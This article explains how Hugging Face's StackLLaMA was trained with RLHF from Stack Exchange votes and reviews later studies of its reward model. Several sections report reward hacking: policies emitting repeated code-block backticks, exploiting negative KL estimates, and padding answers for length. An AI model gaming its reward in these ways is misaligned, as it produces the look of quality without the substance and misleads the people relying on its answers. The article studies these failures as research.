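# StackLLaMA: Hugging Face's open demonstration of reinforcement learning from human feedback

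## What StackLLaMA is and who made it

StackLLaMA is a language model that answers questions in the manner of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer websites that includes its best-known site, Stack Overflow, for programming. Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open machine-learning software, published the model on 5 April 2023 with a tutorial titled *StackLLaMA: A hands-on guide to train LLaMA with RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that OpenAI used to make ChatGPT and Anthropic used to make Claude. StackLLaMA starts from the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights).

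The tutorial explains each stage of training with code excerpts and describes the problems its authors ran into. Hugging Face added the full scripts to TRL, its open-source library for this kind of training. It also put the trained weights on the Hub, its public repository of models and data, and opened a web page where anyone could type a question and read the model's answer. Hugging Face's sample questions for the demo range from how to sort a list in Python to how many helicopters a llama can eat in one sitting. By default, the page stored what visitors typed so that it could be used to improve and evaluate the model, but a checkbox let them opt out. The demo page, *stack-llama*, later displayed only a runtime error.

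### The method in outline

A pretrained model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, from a large body of text. Meta trained the LLaMA models on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens. Such a model can continue almost any passage, but it was not trained specifically to be helpful. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both occur in its training text.

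In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers continue the same next-token training on text from the task they care about, here questions followed by answers. The model learns the form of a Stack Exchange answer, but it still has no measure of how much better people would find one answer than another. The human feedback is meant to supply that measure.

The feedback comes as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one question and a label for the one that people preferred. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer from December 2022, says that asking people to score each answer works badly in practice, because they use the scale differently and their scores are noisy. Comparisons are easier to combine. Most RLHF projects pay annotators to make them, but the StackLLaMA team took theirs from votes that Stack Exchange users had already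 cast.

The developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. Training teaches the model to score the preferred answer in each pair higher than the other. The reward model then replaces the human judges during the last stage, when the language model writes far more answers than people could rate in time.

In that last stage the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens. The policy writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats with a new batch. StackLLaMA's algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy so that one bad batch does not destabilise the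 training.

Many small updates can still move the policy far from its starting point. The reward model only approximates human preferences and gives high scores to some strings of gibberish, so a policy trained only to maximize the score can end up producing them. The developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model made after supervised fine-tuning. For each answer from the policy, the reference model only calculates how probable the same tokens would have been before reinforcement learning began. The further the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, the more the training program subtracts from the reward. This deduction is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With the penalty, the highest total reward goes to answers that score well and that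 the fine-tuned model might plausibly have written.

All this requires several large models at the same time, and fully training even one of them takes a great deal of memory. StackLLaMA reduces the memory needed by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which are small sets of new weights added beside some of a model's existing layers. Training changes only these new weights. The adapter file from the reinforcement learning stage, in Hugging Face's *llama-7b-se-rl-peft* repository, is 33.6 megabytes, while 7 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 14 gigabytes.

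### RLHF in early 2023

RLHF was several years old when StackLLaMA appeared. OpenAI had released the first code for applying it to language models in 2019, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method became widely known only with ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had described their versions in research papers but kept the code and model weights behind their products private, so outsiders could not rerun the procedure.

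Hugging Face's explainer was a first response to this. It was written by Nathan Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla and published on 9 December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out (Lambert et al., 2022). It explained the three stages of RLHF in words and diagrams and surveyed the open tools. Besides TRL, these were trlX, an expanded offshoot of TRL that the group CarperAI had built for larger models, and RL4LMs, a library with a wider choice of algorithms. The explainer did not include a worked training run. It also identified a shortage of data that better software could not fix. A typical reward model needed about 50,000 labelled comparisons, which Hugging Face thought more than academic laboratories could afford, and the only large open dataset of general-purpose comparisons came from Anthropic.

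Outsiders also lacked a strong model of manageable size to start from until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. According to Hugging Face's *2023, year of open LLMs* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta gave the weights to people who applied through a form, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. In March, a Stanford group released Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written instructions, and the research group LMSYS released Vicuna, a LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Both projects used only supervised fine-tuning, while StackLLaMA, which was also built on LLaMA, added a reward model and reinforcement learning.

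StackLLaMA followed an earlier public walkthrough of RLHF. *Implementing RLHF*, published in January 2023 on the site of Weights & Biases, a company whose software records training runs, applied trlX to summarising text. Summarisation is a narrow task, and OpenAI had already published comparison data for it. StackLLaMA used open-ended questions about programming, mathematics, physics and many other subjects, with feedback that was free to collect. Its authors also kept memory needs low enough that, by their account, anyone could run the example on a single graphics processor, although their own main run used 24.

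StackLLaMA was built with TRL, a library that was then three years old. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the TRL repository to 27 March 2020. The name first stood for Transformer Reinforcement Learning, after the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. TRL began as a research codebase, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced a much larger and more stable version. In April 2023 the demo page still linked to the code under von Werra's personal account name. TRL was then mainly a tool for fine-tuning language models with PPO, and StackLLaMA provided a complete example on a model that people wanted to use. Most of the tutorial soon became a page of the library's manual, Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*.

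### The authors

The tutorial's citation names seven people: Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada, Kashif Rasul, Lewis Tunstall and Leandro von Werra, followed by Nazneen Rajani and Nathan Lambert. An early model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model on the Hub, lists only the first five (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023, *Llama-se-rl-peft*). The list of seven is the better one to use, because Rajani and Lambert also appear in the later card from Hugging Face and in the reward model's card.

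Six of the seven team members, all except Rajani, are also listed as authors in TRL's citation, with von Werra first. He and Lambert had also co-written the December explainer. Another co-author of the explainer, Castricato, commented on a draft of the StackLLaMA tutorial. The demo reused a design by Philipp Schmid.

StackLLaMA is also connected to H4, a small Hugging Face team that worked on training models to follow human feedback. The raw Stack Exchange data are on the Hub under the team's account, HuggingFaceH4. Beeching, Rajani and Lambert are listed as members of H4 Community, a Hub group for the team's community projects. However, the tutorial was published under Hugging Face's name, and this evidence is not enough to call StackLLaMA an H4 product.

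### Licences

Four sets of terms apply to StackLLaMA. One is the TRL code's Apache 2.0 licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use. Another is the Stack Exchange text's Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, which requires anyone who republishes the text to credit its author and release any adaptations under the same terms.

Because LLaMA's licence was restrictive, Hugging Face released only adapter weights for StackLLaMA, in three repositories. *llama-7b-se-peft* holds the adapter from supervised fine-tuning, *Llama-se-rm-peft* describes the one for the reward model, and the third holds the result of reinforcement learning. The adapters don't work without the original LLaMA weights, so readers who wanted to run StackLLaMA themselves had to apply to Meta for those weights, convert them to Hugging Face's file format with a script, and then add the adapters. The recipe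 was open to everyone, but only people Meta had approved could use the finished model, and only for non-commercial purposes.

The adapters have their own licence. Beeching and colleagues put them under Apache 2.0 in a first draft of the model card, when its link to the tutorial was still blank. Yacine Jernite, a colleague at Hugging Face, then replaced this with OpenRAIL-M, which allows free reuse but forbids a list of harmful applications. Hugging Face's record of the edit reads "change of license + expanded intended use and limitations", and the expanded text mattered more to readers than the new licence.

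### Stated purpose and limits

In the first draft, Beeching and colleagues presented StackLLaMA as a tool suitable for answering questions about programming, mathematics and physics, and cautioned that it might do poorly on other subjects or on highly technical points. In the revision, they offered it more modestly as a demonstration that a language model can follow a target behaviour, in this case writing answers that Stack Exchange users would have rated highly. They added that it should not replace human expertise and that users should check its answers against other sources. The notice on the demo page likewise described the app and the model as educational tools for explaining RLHF with TRL. A later and more formal card, which Margaret Mitchell helped to write, lists replacing human expertise as a use outside the model's scope.

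The target is an answer that users would have rated highly. Such an answer is often correct, especially on a programming site where readers can try the code, but it need not be. Votes record approval, and a reward model trained on them has no separate check on the facts. Beeching and colleagues acknowledge that StackLLaMA may give incorrect or misleading answers, but they attribute this to the limitations of LLaMA and do not discuss the votes as a possible cause.

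They also warn that the model may copy answers from its training data word for word, and they call for research into tracing its output back to the sources. One concern is reliability, since an old answer may no longer be correct. Another is the licence. People wrote their Stack Exchange answers on the condition that anyone reusing them would give credit, and the model's verbatim copies don't include the author's name.

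The last limit concerns whose preferences the model learned. Beeching and colleagues address this using Stack Overflow's 2022 developer survey, since that site contributes a large part of the data. Most respondents identified as White or European, as men, and as between 25 and 34 years old. They were mostly based in the United States, with a sizeable group in India. The authors ask developers to consider how these contributors differ from the eventual users before deciding what the model is fit for. The survey is indirect evidence because it covers only one site of the network and describes people who chose to fill in a questionnaire, who may differ from those who voted on answers. The authors also expect the mix to vary by topic. But the votes were the only human feedback in the procedure, so the reward model learned from any slant among the voters. Language narrowed the group further, as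 the later card describes the model's languages as predominantly English, with some data in 19 others.

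## How the model was trained, from votes to PPO

### From votes to preference pairs

Besides the votes, the *StackLLaMA* tutorial used the Stack Exchange records of accepted answers, since the person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, credits Nathan Lambert, Lewis Tunstall, Nazneen Rajani and Tristan Thrush with compiling the raw collection in 2023 under the name *stack-exchange-preferences*.

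The rule for turning votes into preferences comes from an Anthropic study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). An answer's score is log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the questioner accepted it. An answer with a negative vote count scores −1.

| Answer | log2(1 + upvotes) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, 30 upvotes | 4.95 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
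| Not accepted, 44 upvotes | 5.49 | 5 |
| Not accepted, 22 upvotes | 4.52 | 5 |
| Not accepted, 4 upvotes | 2.32 | 2 |
| Not accepted, no votes | 0 | 0 |
| Negative vote count | none | −1 |

If a question drew the accepted answer with 30 upvotes, which scores 6, and the one with 4, which scores 2, the accepted answer becomes the preferred half of a pair. The label records only which answer scored higher, so a 6 against a 5 counts as much in training as a 6 against a 2. The logarithm therefore has two effects. First, rounding it creates ties. Every unaccepted answer with 22 to 44 upvotes scores 5, and Askell and colleagues paired only answers with different scores, so many close comparisons are excluded. Second, the logarithm makes acceptance worth roughly a doubling of the votes. An accepted answer with 30 upvotes beats an unaccepted one with 44, ties with one that has 45, and loses only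 to one with 90 or more.

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, describe the rule slightly differently. They give −1 to answers with no votes as well as to downvoted ones, whereas the original rule scores answers with no votes higher. This discrepancy did not change their data, because they downloaded Hugging Face's finished pairs.

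Askell and colleagues used Stack Exchange votes only for the first stage of training their preference model (another name for a reward model). They trained it on 5.8 million pairs, one per question, and then on a smaller set of comparisons from their target task. StackLLaMA had no later stage to correct what its reward model had learned from the votes.

The processed dataset is Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*. The team converted the web pages' HTML into Markdown, a plain-text format that keeps code blocks and lists readable, and then paired the answers to each question. A question with 12 answers allows up to 66 pairs, so the team sampled at most ten pairs per question to keep popular questions from dominating. They then shuffled the dataset so that pairs from the same question would not sit next to each other. Hugging Face lists its size as between 10 million and 100 million entries.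 Hugging Face's model card points to separate portions of the dataset for supervised fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning.

Every stage used the same text layout: "Question:" followed by the question, a blank line, then "Answer:" followed by the answer. The reward model therefore received the policy's answers in the same form as the human answers it was trained on.

### Fitting the model into memory

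Hugging Face explains in TRL's manual why even the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, was too large to train in the ordinary way. Each parameter takes 2 bytes in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and Adam, the optimiser that calculates how far to change each weight, stores about 8 more bytes per parameter. That comes to about 70 gigabytes, and the intermediate results of the calculation take up more, so an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory would run out.

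The team loaded LLaMA's weights in an 8-bit format, which uses one byte per parameter and reduced the model to 7 gigabytes. Weights stored this coarsely are hard to train because most updates would be smaller than the gap between neighbouring values, so the team froze them and trained only LoRA adapters.

For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + (α / r) · B · A

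If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter counts. At rank 16, A and B together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, while W holds 16,777,216, or 128 times as many. Adam now uses extra bytes only for the small matrices. But training can change W only in ways that a product of such thin matrices can express.

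The settings file Hugging Face released with the supervised fine-tuning adapter sets the rank to 16 and α to 32. It applies the adapter to only two matrices in each layer, the query and value projections. These are part of attention, the mechanism that lets the processing of each token draw on earlier tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA has 32 layers, so the adapter covers 64 matrices and has about 8.4 million trainable weights, roughly 0.12 percent of the model. At 4 bytes each, these weights take up 33.6 megabytes, the size of the adapter file Hugging Face published.

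As a rule of thumb, Hugging Face allows 1.2 to 1.4 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters for the entire fine-tuning setup, depending on the batch size and the length of the texts. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 8.4 to 9.8 gigabytes, and a single 80-gigabyte A100 could hold a model of 50 to 60 billion parameters. Training on one processor can still be slow, so the manual recommends data parallelism, in which each processor holds a copy of the whole setup and works on different batches.

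### Supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a policy writes, so the policy has to produce passable ones from the start. The team first trained LLaMA on a subset of the Stack Exchange text. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

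The team used packing to avoid padding short texts with dummy tokens, the usual way to batch texts of different lengths. Dummy tokens take up computing time without teaching the model anything. The team's program instead joins many texts into one long sequence, with an end-of-sequence token between them, and cuts it into blocks that exactly fill the model's context (the amount of text it can process at once). Every token in a block then contributes to training, including the tokens of the questions. The cuts sometimes fall in the middle of an answer, which does little harm with more than 10 million examples, but Hugging Face suggests a conventional loader for small datasets.

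This stage of training ran for a few thousand steps. The team then merged the adapter into LLaMA by adding (α / r) · B · A to each adapted matrix. The result was an ordinary model with no separate adapter, to which new adapters could be added for the reward model and for PPO.

### The reward model

To build a reward model from the fine-tuned LLaMA, the developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs one number. They train the model to predict which of two answers people would rate higher, which Hugging Face reports works better in practice than predicting each answer's vote score directly.

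The reward model reads the question with the preferred answer and gives a score r_j, then reads it with the other answer and gives r_k. The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(r_j − r_k)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which σ(r_j − r_k) is the probability that a person prefers answer j.

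Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the reward model had the scores reversed, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to one minus the probability, so the adjustment would more than double, from 0.31 to 0.69. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong, including pairs where the votes were a poor guide.

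The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and zero does not mark an average answer.

The team trained on 100,000 pairs and set aside another 50,000 for evaluation. The training set was twice the size that Hugging Face's December explainer had called typical, but at most 1 percent of the pairs available. They went through it once, with a batch size of 4 and an adapter of rank 8, half the rank used for supervised fine-tuning. They kept α at 32 and raised dropout from 0.05 to 0.1. Dropout is the fraction of the adapter's inputs randomly set to zero during training to prevent overfitting.

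Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had trained their preference model both to compare answers and to predict the text of the better one, token by token. When they used the comparison loss alone, the warm-up on forum votes often left the model worse at later tasks than no warm-up at all. They suspected that the model was learning trivial features such as the length of the text. StackLLaMA's loss has only the comparison term, but their result does not apply to it directly, because they tested models moved to new tasks and StackLLaMA's reward model stayed with Stack Exchange questions.

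### The PPO loop

Zhu and colleagues describe each answer as one episode in reinforcement learning for language models. The episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit, and the reward model scores the answer only after that. PPO has to convert that one score into adjustments for every token in the answer.

For each answer, the program draws the number of new tokens from a set range, so the answers vary in length. It then joins each answer to its question and passes the text to the reward model. The scorer is labelled a "sentiment" pipeline in TRL's code. The name matches TRL's introductory example, documented in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which uses a film-review classifier to compute the reward. Any function that turns a text into one number can serve as the scorer.

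Next the program subtracts a constant, the reward baseline, from every score. This sets a useful zero point, which the reward model's training left undefined. If typical answers scored 3 and PPO initially predicted a score of 0, even poor answers would at first score above the prediction. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a common variant in which developers shift the scores so that the fine-tuned model's answers average zero, which makes PPO more stable.

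### The penalised reward

The quantity that PPO tries to increase is

R = r − β · KL

Here r is the reward model's score after the subtraction, KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. TRL estimates KL from the sampled answer. For each token, it subtracts the log probability under the reference model from the log probability under the policy. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the token adds log 2, or 0.69, to the estimate. With β at 0.2, that token reduces the reward by 0.14. The sum over an answer is a noisy estimate and can be negative for a particular answer, although the true divergence is never negative.

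In TRL 0.11.4, released after StackLLaMA, β starts at 0.2 by default. During training, the library raises β when the measured divergence exceeds a target of 6 and lowers it when the divergence is below it. These defaults show the usual scale of the numbers, but the StackLLaMA team may have chosen different values.

### Credit for each token

A reward of 2 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore uses a value function, V, which estimates the reward still to come from any point in an answer. After each token, the program calculates

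δ = R_t + γ · V(after) − V(before)

where R_t is the reward at that token. For most tokens this is only the KL penalty, and the reward model's score arrives at the last one. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, but TRL's default of 1 leaves them at full weight. If the value estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the policy adds a token, and the penalty is negligible, δ is 0.3.

The advantage, A, is a weighted sum of a token's δ and the δs of the tokens after it. Each token's weight is 0.95 times the previous one by default in TRL. A positive advantage means the answer went better from this token on than the value function predicted. The program trains the value function at the same time by reducing the squared error of its estimates.

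In TRL, the value function is a small extra layer on top of the policy, called a value head. LLaMA's state at each token consists of 4,096 numbers, so a layer that reduces them to one needs about 4,096 weights, or 16.4 kilobytes. This is consistent with the 17.5-kilobyte file that Hugging Face stored next to the PPO adapter. The adapter is as large as the one from supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the team trained the same number of adapter weights in both stages.

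### The clipped objective

PPO uses the advantages to decide which tokens to make more likely. Its objective, which training tries to maximise, is

L = E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

E is the average over the sampled tokens. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. It starts at 1 and changes as the program makes several passes over the same answers, four by default in TRL. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε set to 0.2 by default in TRL, and min takes the smaller of the two products.

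If a token has an advantage of 1 and the old policy gave it a probability of 0.10, raising that probability to 0.12 brings both ρ and the objective to 1.2. Raising it further to 0.15 brings ρ to 1.5, but the objective stays at 1.2 because it uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products. For a token with an advantage of −1, lowering the probability stops improving the objective once ρ reaches 0.8. If an earlier update has instead raised that token's ρ to 1.5, the unclipped product is −1.5 and the clipped product is −1.2. The objective uses −1.5, so clipping does not limit the correction.

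The ratio ρ resets with each batch, so only the KL penalty counters slow drift over many batches. Zhu and colleagues object that clipping biases the estimate of how much the policy has improved, and that PPO has many interacting settings to tune.

### One base for policy and reference

PPO normally keeps at least four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Santacroce and colleagues, who re-created the StackLLaMA experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, estimated that training all the weights this way, one example at a time, would take 220 gigabytes. With LoRA adapters and still four separate base models, they measured 68 gigabytes.

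StackLLaMA needs fewer copies because the policy and the reference model share one base, the merged fine-tuned model, which the team loaded in 8-bit form and froze. The policy is this base with the PPO adapter switched on. The program can switch the adapter off and run the text through again to get the reference model's probability for an answer. B conventionally starts at zero in a new LoRA adapter, so the policy and the reference model are identical at the first step and the KL penalty begins at zero. The value head adds almost no parameters, so the reward model is the only other full-size network.

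Santacroce and colleagues call this switching Dynamic LoRA. They also applied it to the reward model and the value function, which in their setup differ only by an adapter, and saved about 20 percent of the memory. Their Hydra-PPO put all four roles on a single base model, cutting the memory for model weights from 53.2 to 15.9 gigabytes. They used the freed memory to run batches of four examples instead of one, and the time per example fell from 18.75 seconds to 6.47.

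## What went wrong with PPO, and what others found on the same data

In the *StackLlama* tutorial, the team describes the released model as the result of "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as β and the batch size, and a sweep is a series of runs with different values. The team doesn't say how many runs failed or which settings caused the failures. Unstable training is still common enough that Hugging Face added diagnostic tools to TRL in January 2026, according to Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026).

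### The code-block exploit

In some runs, the reward rose suddenly, and the policy's outputs turned out to be mostly three backticks, repeated over and over. In Markdown, three backticks open or close a block of code. Stack Exchange answers with code blocks usually rank higher than answers without them, and the reward model had learned this association from the votes. The association is a reasonable guide for human answers, because people who type the backticks put code between them. But the policy could get a high score by producing the backticks alone. This is reward hacking, which means gaining a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of answering better.

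Such a failure looks like a big improvement on a chart of the average reward. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a page of TRL's manual, therefore recommends watching the KL divergence alongside the reward and reading samples of the model's output.

StackLLaMA reports that the exploit appeared fairly rarely and says the KL penalty should counteract it. The fine-tuned model would almost never fill an answer with backticks, so a policy that starts doing this is penalized. This protection probably weakens as the string repeats. Language models tend to predict that a repeated string will continue, so after a few repetitions the fine-tuned model also gives the next one a high probability, and the penalty per token shrinks.

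### When the penalty becomes a bonus

The KL penalty can also fail by rewarding the policy for drifting. TRL's estimate of the divergence can be negative for a single answer, but its average over many samples cannot fall below zero as long as the program samples every token from the policy's own probabilities. Some common text-generation settings break that condition.

One of them is top-k sampling, in which the program draws only from the k most probable tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the policy has moved some probability from the top two tokens, A and B, to many others, each still less likely than B.

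| | Token A | Token B | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Policy's probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the KL estimate when drawn | −0.51 | −0.41 | +0.92 |

If the program drew from all the tokens, half the draws would contribute +0.92, and the average would be +0.22. With top-k sampling, it draws only A and B, which both contribute negative amounts, so the average is −0.47. The estimate has gone down even though the policy has moved away from the reference model.

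A forced minimum length has a similar effect. The program cannot draw the end-of-sequence token until the answer is long enough. If the reference model gives that token a probability of 0.1 and the policy raises it to 0.6, the combined probability of the other tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.4. If they all shrink in proportion, each token drawn adds log(0.4 / 0.9), or −0.81, to the estimate, and a dozen of them bring it close to −10. The FAQ describes the policy lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token, but that would make the drawn tokens more probable and raise the estimate.

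A negative KL estimate turns the deduction into a bonus. Suppose β = 0.2. An answer with a reward model score of 0.5 and a KL estimate of −10 gets a total reward of 0.5 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2.5, while a better answer with a score of 1.5 and an estimate of 5 gets only 1.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.5. PPO would then train the policy towards the worse answer. Hugging Face warns that a policy can often exploit this error more easily than it can learn to write answers that score well, and that the bonus can become much larger than the score.

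The remedy is to sample from the policy's full distribution. TRL's recommended settings turn off the minimum length and two methods that discard unlikely tokens, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling (by setting top-p to 1). They also use the end-of-sequence token as padding, since most such models have no padding token, and cap the number of new tokens. With these settings, Hugging Face usually sees no problem, and it advises keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10.

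### No comparison with the fine-tuned model

A rising reward shows that PPO is raising the reward model's scores, but not that the answers are better than those of the fine-tuned model from which PPO started. Showing that requires comparing the two models' answers, which the tutorial leaves to its readers as the next step. It suggests ranking the outputs of different versions, much as the votes had ranked human answers. TRL's manual refers readers to the tutorial for the evaluation. Without a comparison, nobody could tell whether the many failed runs had led to a real improvement or only to a run without visible faults.

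Shen, Chen and colleagues tested the released reward model in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023). They collected pairs of Stack Exchange questions with similar wording but different meanings. For example, one question asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Given one question and both answers, StackLLaMA's reward model scored the right answer higher in 50.1 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50 percent. Given one answer and both questions, it scored the right question higher in 48.2 percent. Three of the researchers also tried both tasks on 100 Stack Exchange examples from their benchmark, and their majority vote was right in 81.0 and 82.1 percent of cases, respectively.

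The test is harder than the reward model's training task, which was to compare two answers to the same question. But in the PPO loop, the reward model's score is the policy's only signal of whether its answer fits the question. Judging by this test, a well-written answer to a slightly different question would score about as high as a correct one. Shen and colleagues varied the wording of the training answers and averaged each score with those of similar training examples, but this raised both figures only to about 53 percent.

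### A re-creation with GPT-4 as the judge

Santacroce and colleagues re-created the experiment in September 2023 and made the missing comparison. They used 150,000 Stack Exchange samples and code adapted from DeepSpeed-Chat, another open RLHF toolkit. For each question, they paired the best answer with up to three others. GPT-4 then chose between different models' answers or declared a tie.

| First model | Second model | First preferred | Second preferred |
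|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | LoRA-PPO | 46.4% | 42.0% |
| SFT | Hydra-PPO | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| Hydra-SFT | Hydra-PPO | 45.2% | 45.6% |
| LoRA-PPO | Hydra-PPO | 36.8% | 51.8% |

LoRA-PPO is the closest of these to StackLLaMA's recipe, and GPT-4 preferred the model from before reinforcement learning. Hydra-PPO beat plain supervised fine-tuning, but it barely improved on its own starting point, Hydra-SFT, which the researchers had trained jointly to write and score answers.

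The smaller gaps may be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which would fit 500 comparisons per pair of models. At that sample size, SFT's 4.4-point lead over LoRA-PPO is about one standard error, too little to show that PPO did harm, while Hydra-PPO's 15-point lead over LoRA-PPO is more than three. The results are therefore stronger evidence that two versions of PPO can differ widely than that PPO makes a Stack Exchange model worse.

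The researchers' reading of the answers supports the less favourable view of LoRA-PPO. Its policies often learned to repeat themselves, and several attempts to fix this failed, but Hydra-PPO avoided the problem. The researchers concluded that PPO was exploiting flaws in the reward model. They may have made this worse by keeping the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with the highest average reward over 20 steps, unless training had obviously diverged, because a policy that exploits the reward model scores well on that measure. GPT-4 was also the only judge, and it may not reliably spot wrong answers to specialised questions.

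Santacroce and colleagues also found that the answers with the most votes were longer on average than the others. They wrote that this led to "trivial reward models", since a model could rank many pairs correctly by length alone. Partly for this reason, they paired only the best answer with the others.

### How much of the gain was length

A month later, in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much length alone could improve results. They stayed closer to the original recipe, using the fine-tuned model that Hugging Face had released, 100,000 of the same pairs, and TRL. A panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared answers to 500 held-out questions.

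Here PPO did beat supervised fine-tuning, with a win rate of 58 percent. The average answer also grew from 203 to 257 tokens. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / 250 − 1|

An answer of 250 tokens gets a reward of 1, and one of 200 or 300 tokens gets 0.8. PPO with this formula won 59 percent of comparisons against the fine-tuned model. Even without reinforcement learning, generating eight answers and keeping the longest won 57 percent. With 500 questions, differences of one or two points between these methods mean little. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may favour long answers, but that would cast doubt on PPO's 58 percent as well.

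The reward model had learned more than length. It agreed with the votes on 70 percent of the pairs, while always choosing the longer answer agrees with them on 59.6 percent. Singhal and colleagues also grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band. They attributed 0.48 of the 0.89 rise in reward, or about half, to something other than length. On a second dataset, of answers to general questions, that share was only 2 percent. The Stack Exchange figure may make PPO look better than it was, because the fine-tuned model's answers were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer. Whatever else the policy learned did not help it win more often than the length formula.

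One of their samples is a question about how to detect when someone unplugs the power cord of a phone running Symbian. Before PPO, the model answered with a list of three links. Afterwards it wrote a longer, numbered explanation with friendly advice and a code snippet, but the advice was about Android.

The experiments also tested StackLLaMA's main safeguard, the KL penalty. Tripling its weight from 0.04 to 0.12 shortened the average answer only from 257 to 250 tokens and made the answers worse, with a win rate of 45 percent against ordinary PPO. The reference model assigns high probability to long answers in good Stack Exchange style, so the penalty does little to discourage them. Subtracting an explicit length penalty from the reward also failed, because training on this dataset no longer converged.

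Changing the preference pairs worked better. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The reward model trained on the remaining pairs matched only 61.9 percent of the votes. But the policy trained on its scores won 57 percent of comparisons against ordinary PPO, with answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO. In another version, the researchers added pairs in which an answer to the right question, even if poorly rated, beat a good answer to a different question. This addresses the weakness that Shen and colleagues measured. Agreement with the votes rose to 72.6 percent, and the resulting policy won 58 percent of comparisons against ordinary PPO, although its answers stayed as long as before.

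The two groups' results for ordinary PPO still differ, at 58 percent for one and a slight loss for the other. They used different reward models, training lengths and judges, so no single cause is clear. One possible cause is that Singhal and colleagues generated their test answers with a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely to appear again. This would hide some of the repetition the other group saw.

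### Length and position in the votes

An earlier study of Stack Exchange voters suggests that their preference for longer answers is partly a mistake, though longer answers may also win votes because they explain more. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed 23 million votes cast in 250 Stack Exchange communities between 2009 and 2014. In its regressions, among the strongest predictors that a user would vote for an answer were the answer's position on the page, its share of all the words written in reply to the question, and whether the questioner had accepted it.

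All three make an answer more noticeable, but they could also be signs of quality. The researchers could separate these explanations for acceptance by comparing votes for an answer before and after the questioner accepted it. Users were more likely to vote for it afterwards, although the text had not improved. The researchers had no equally clear test for length.

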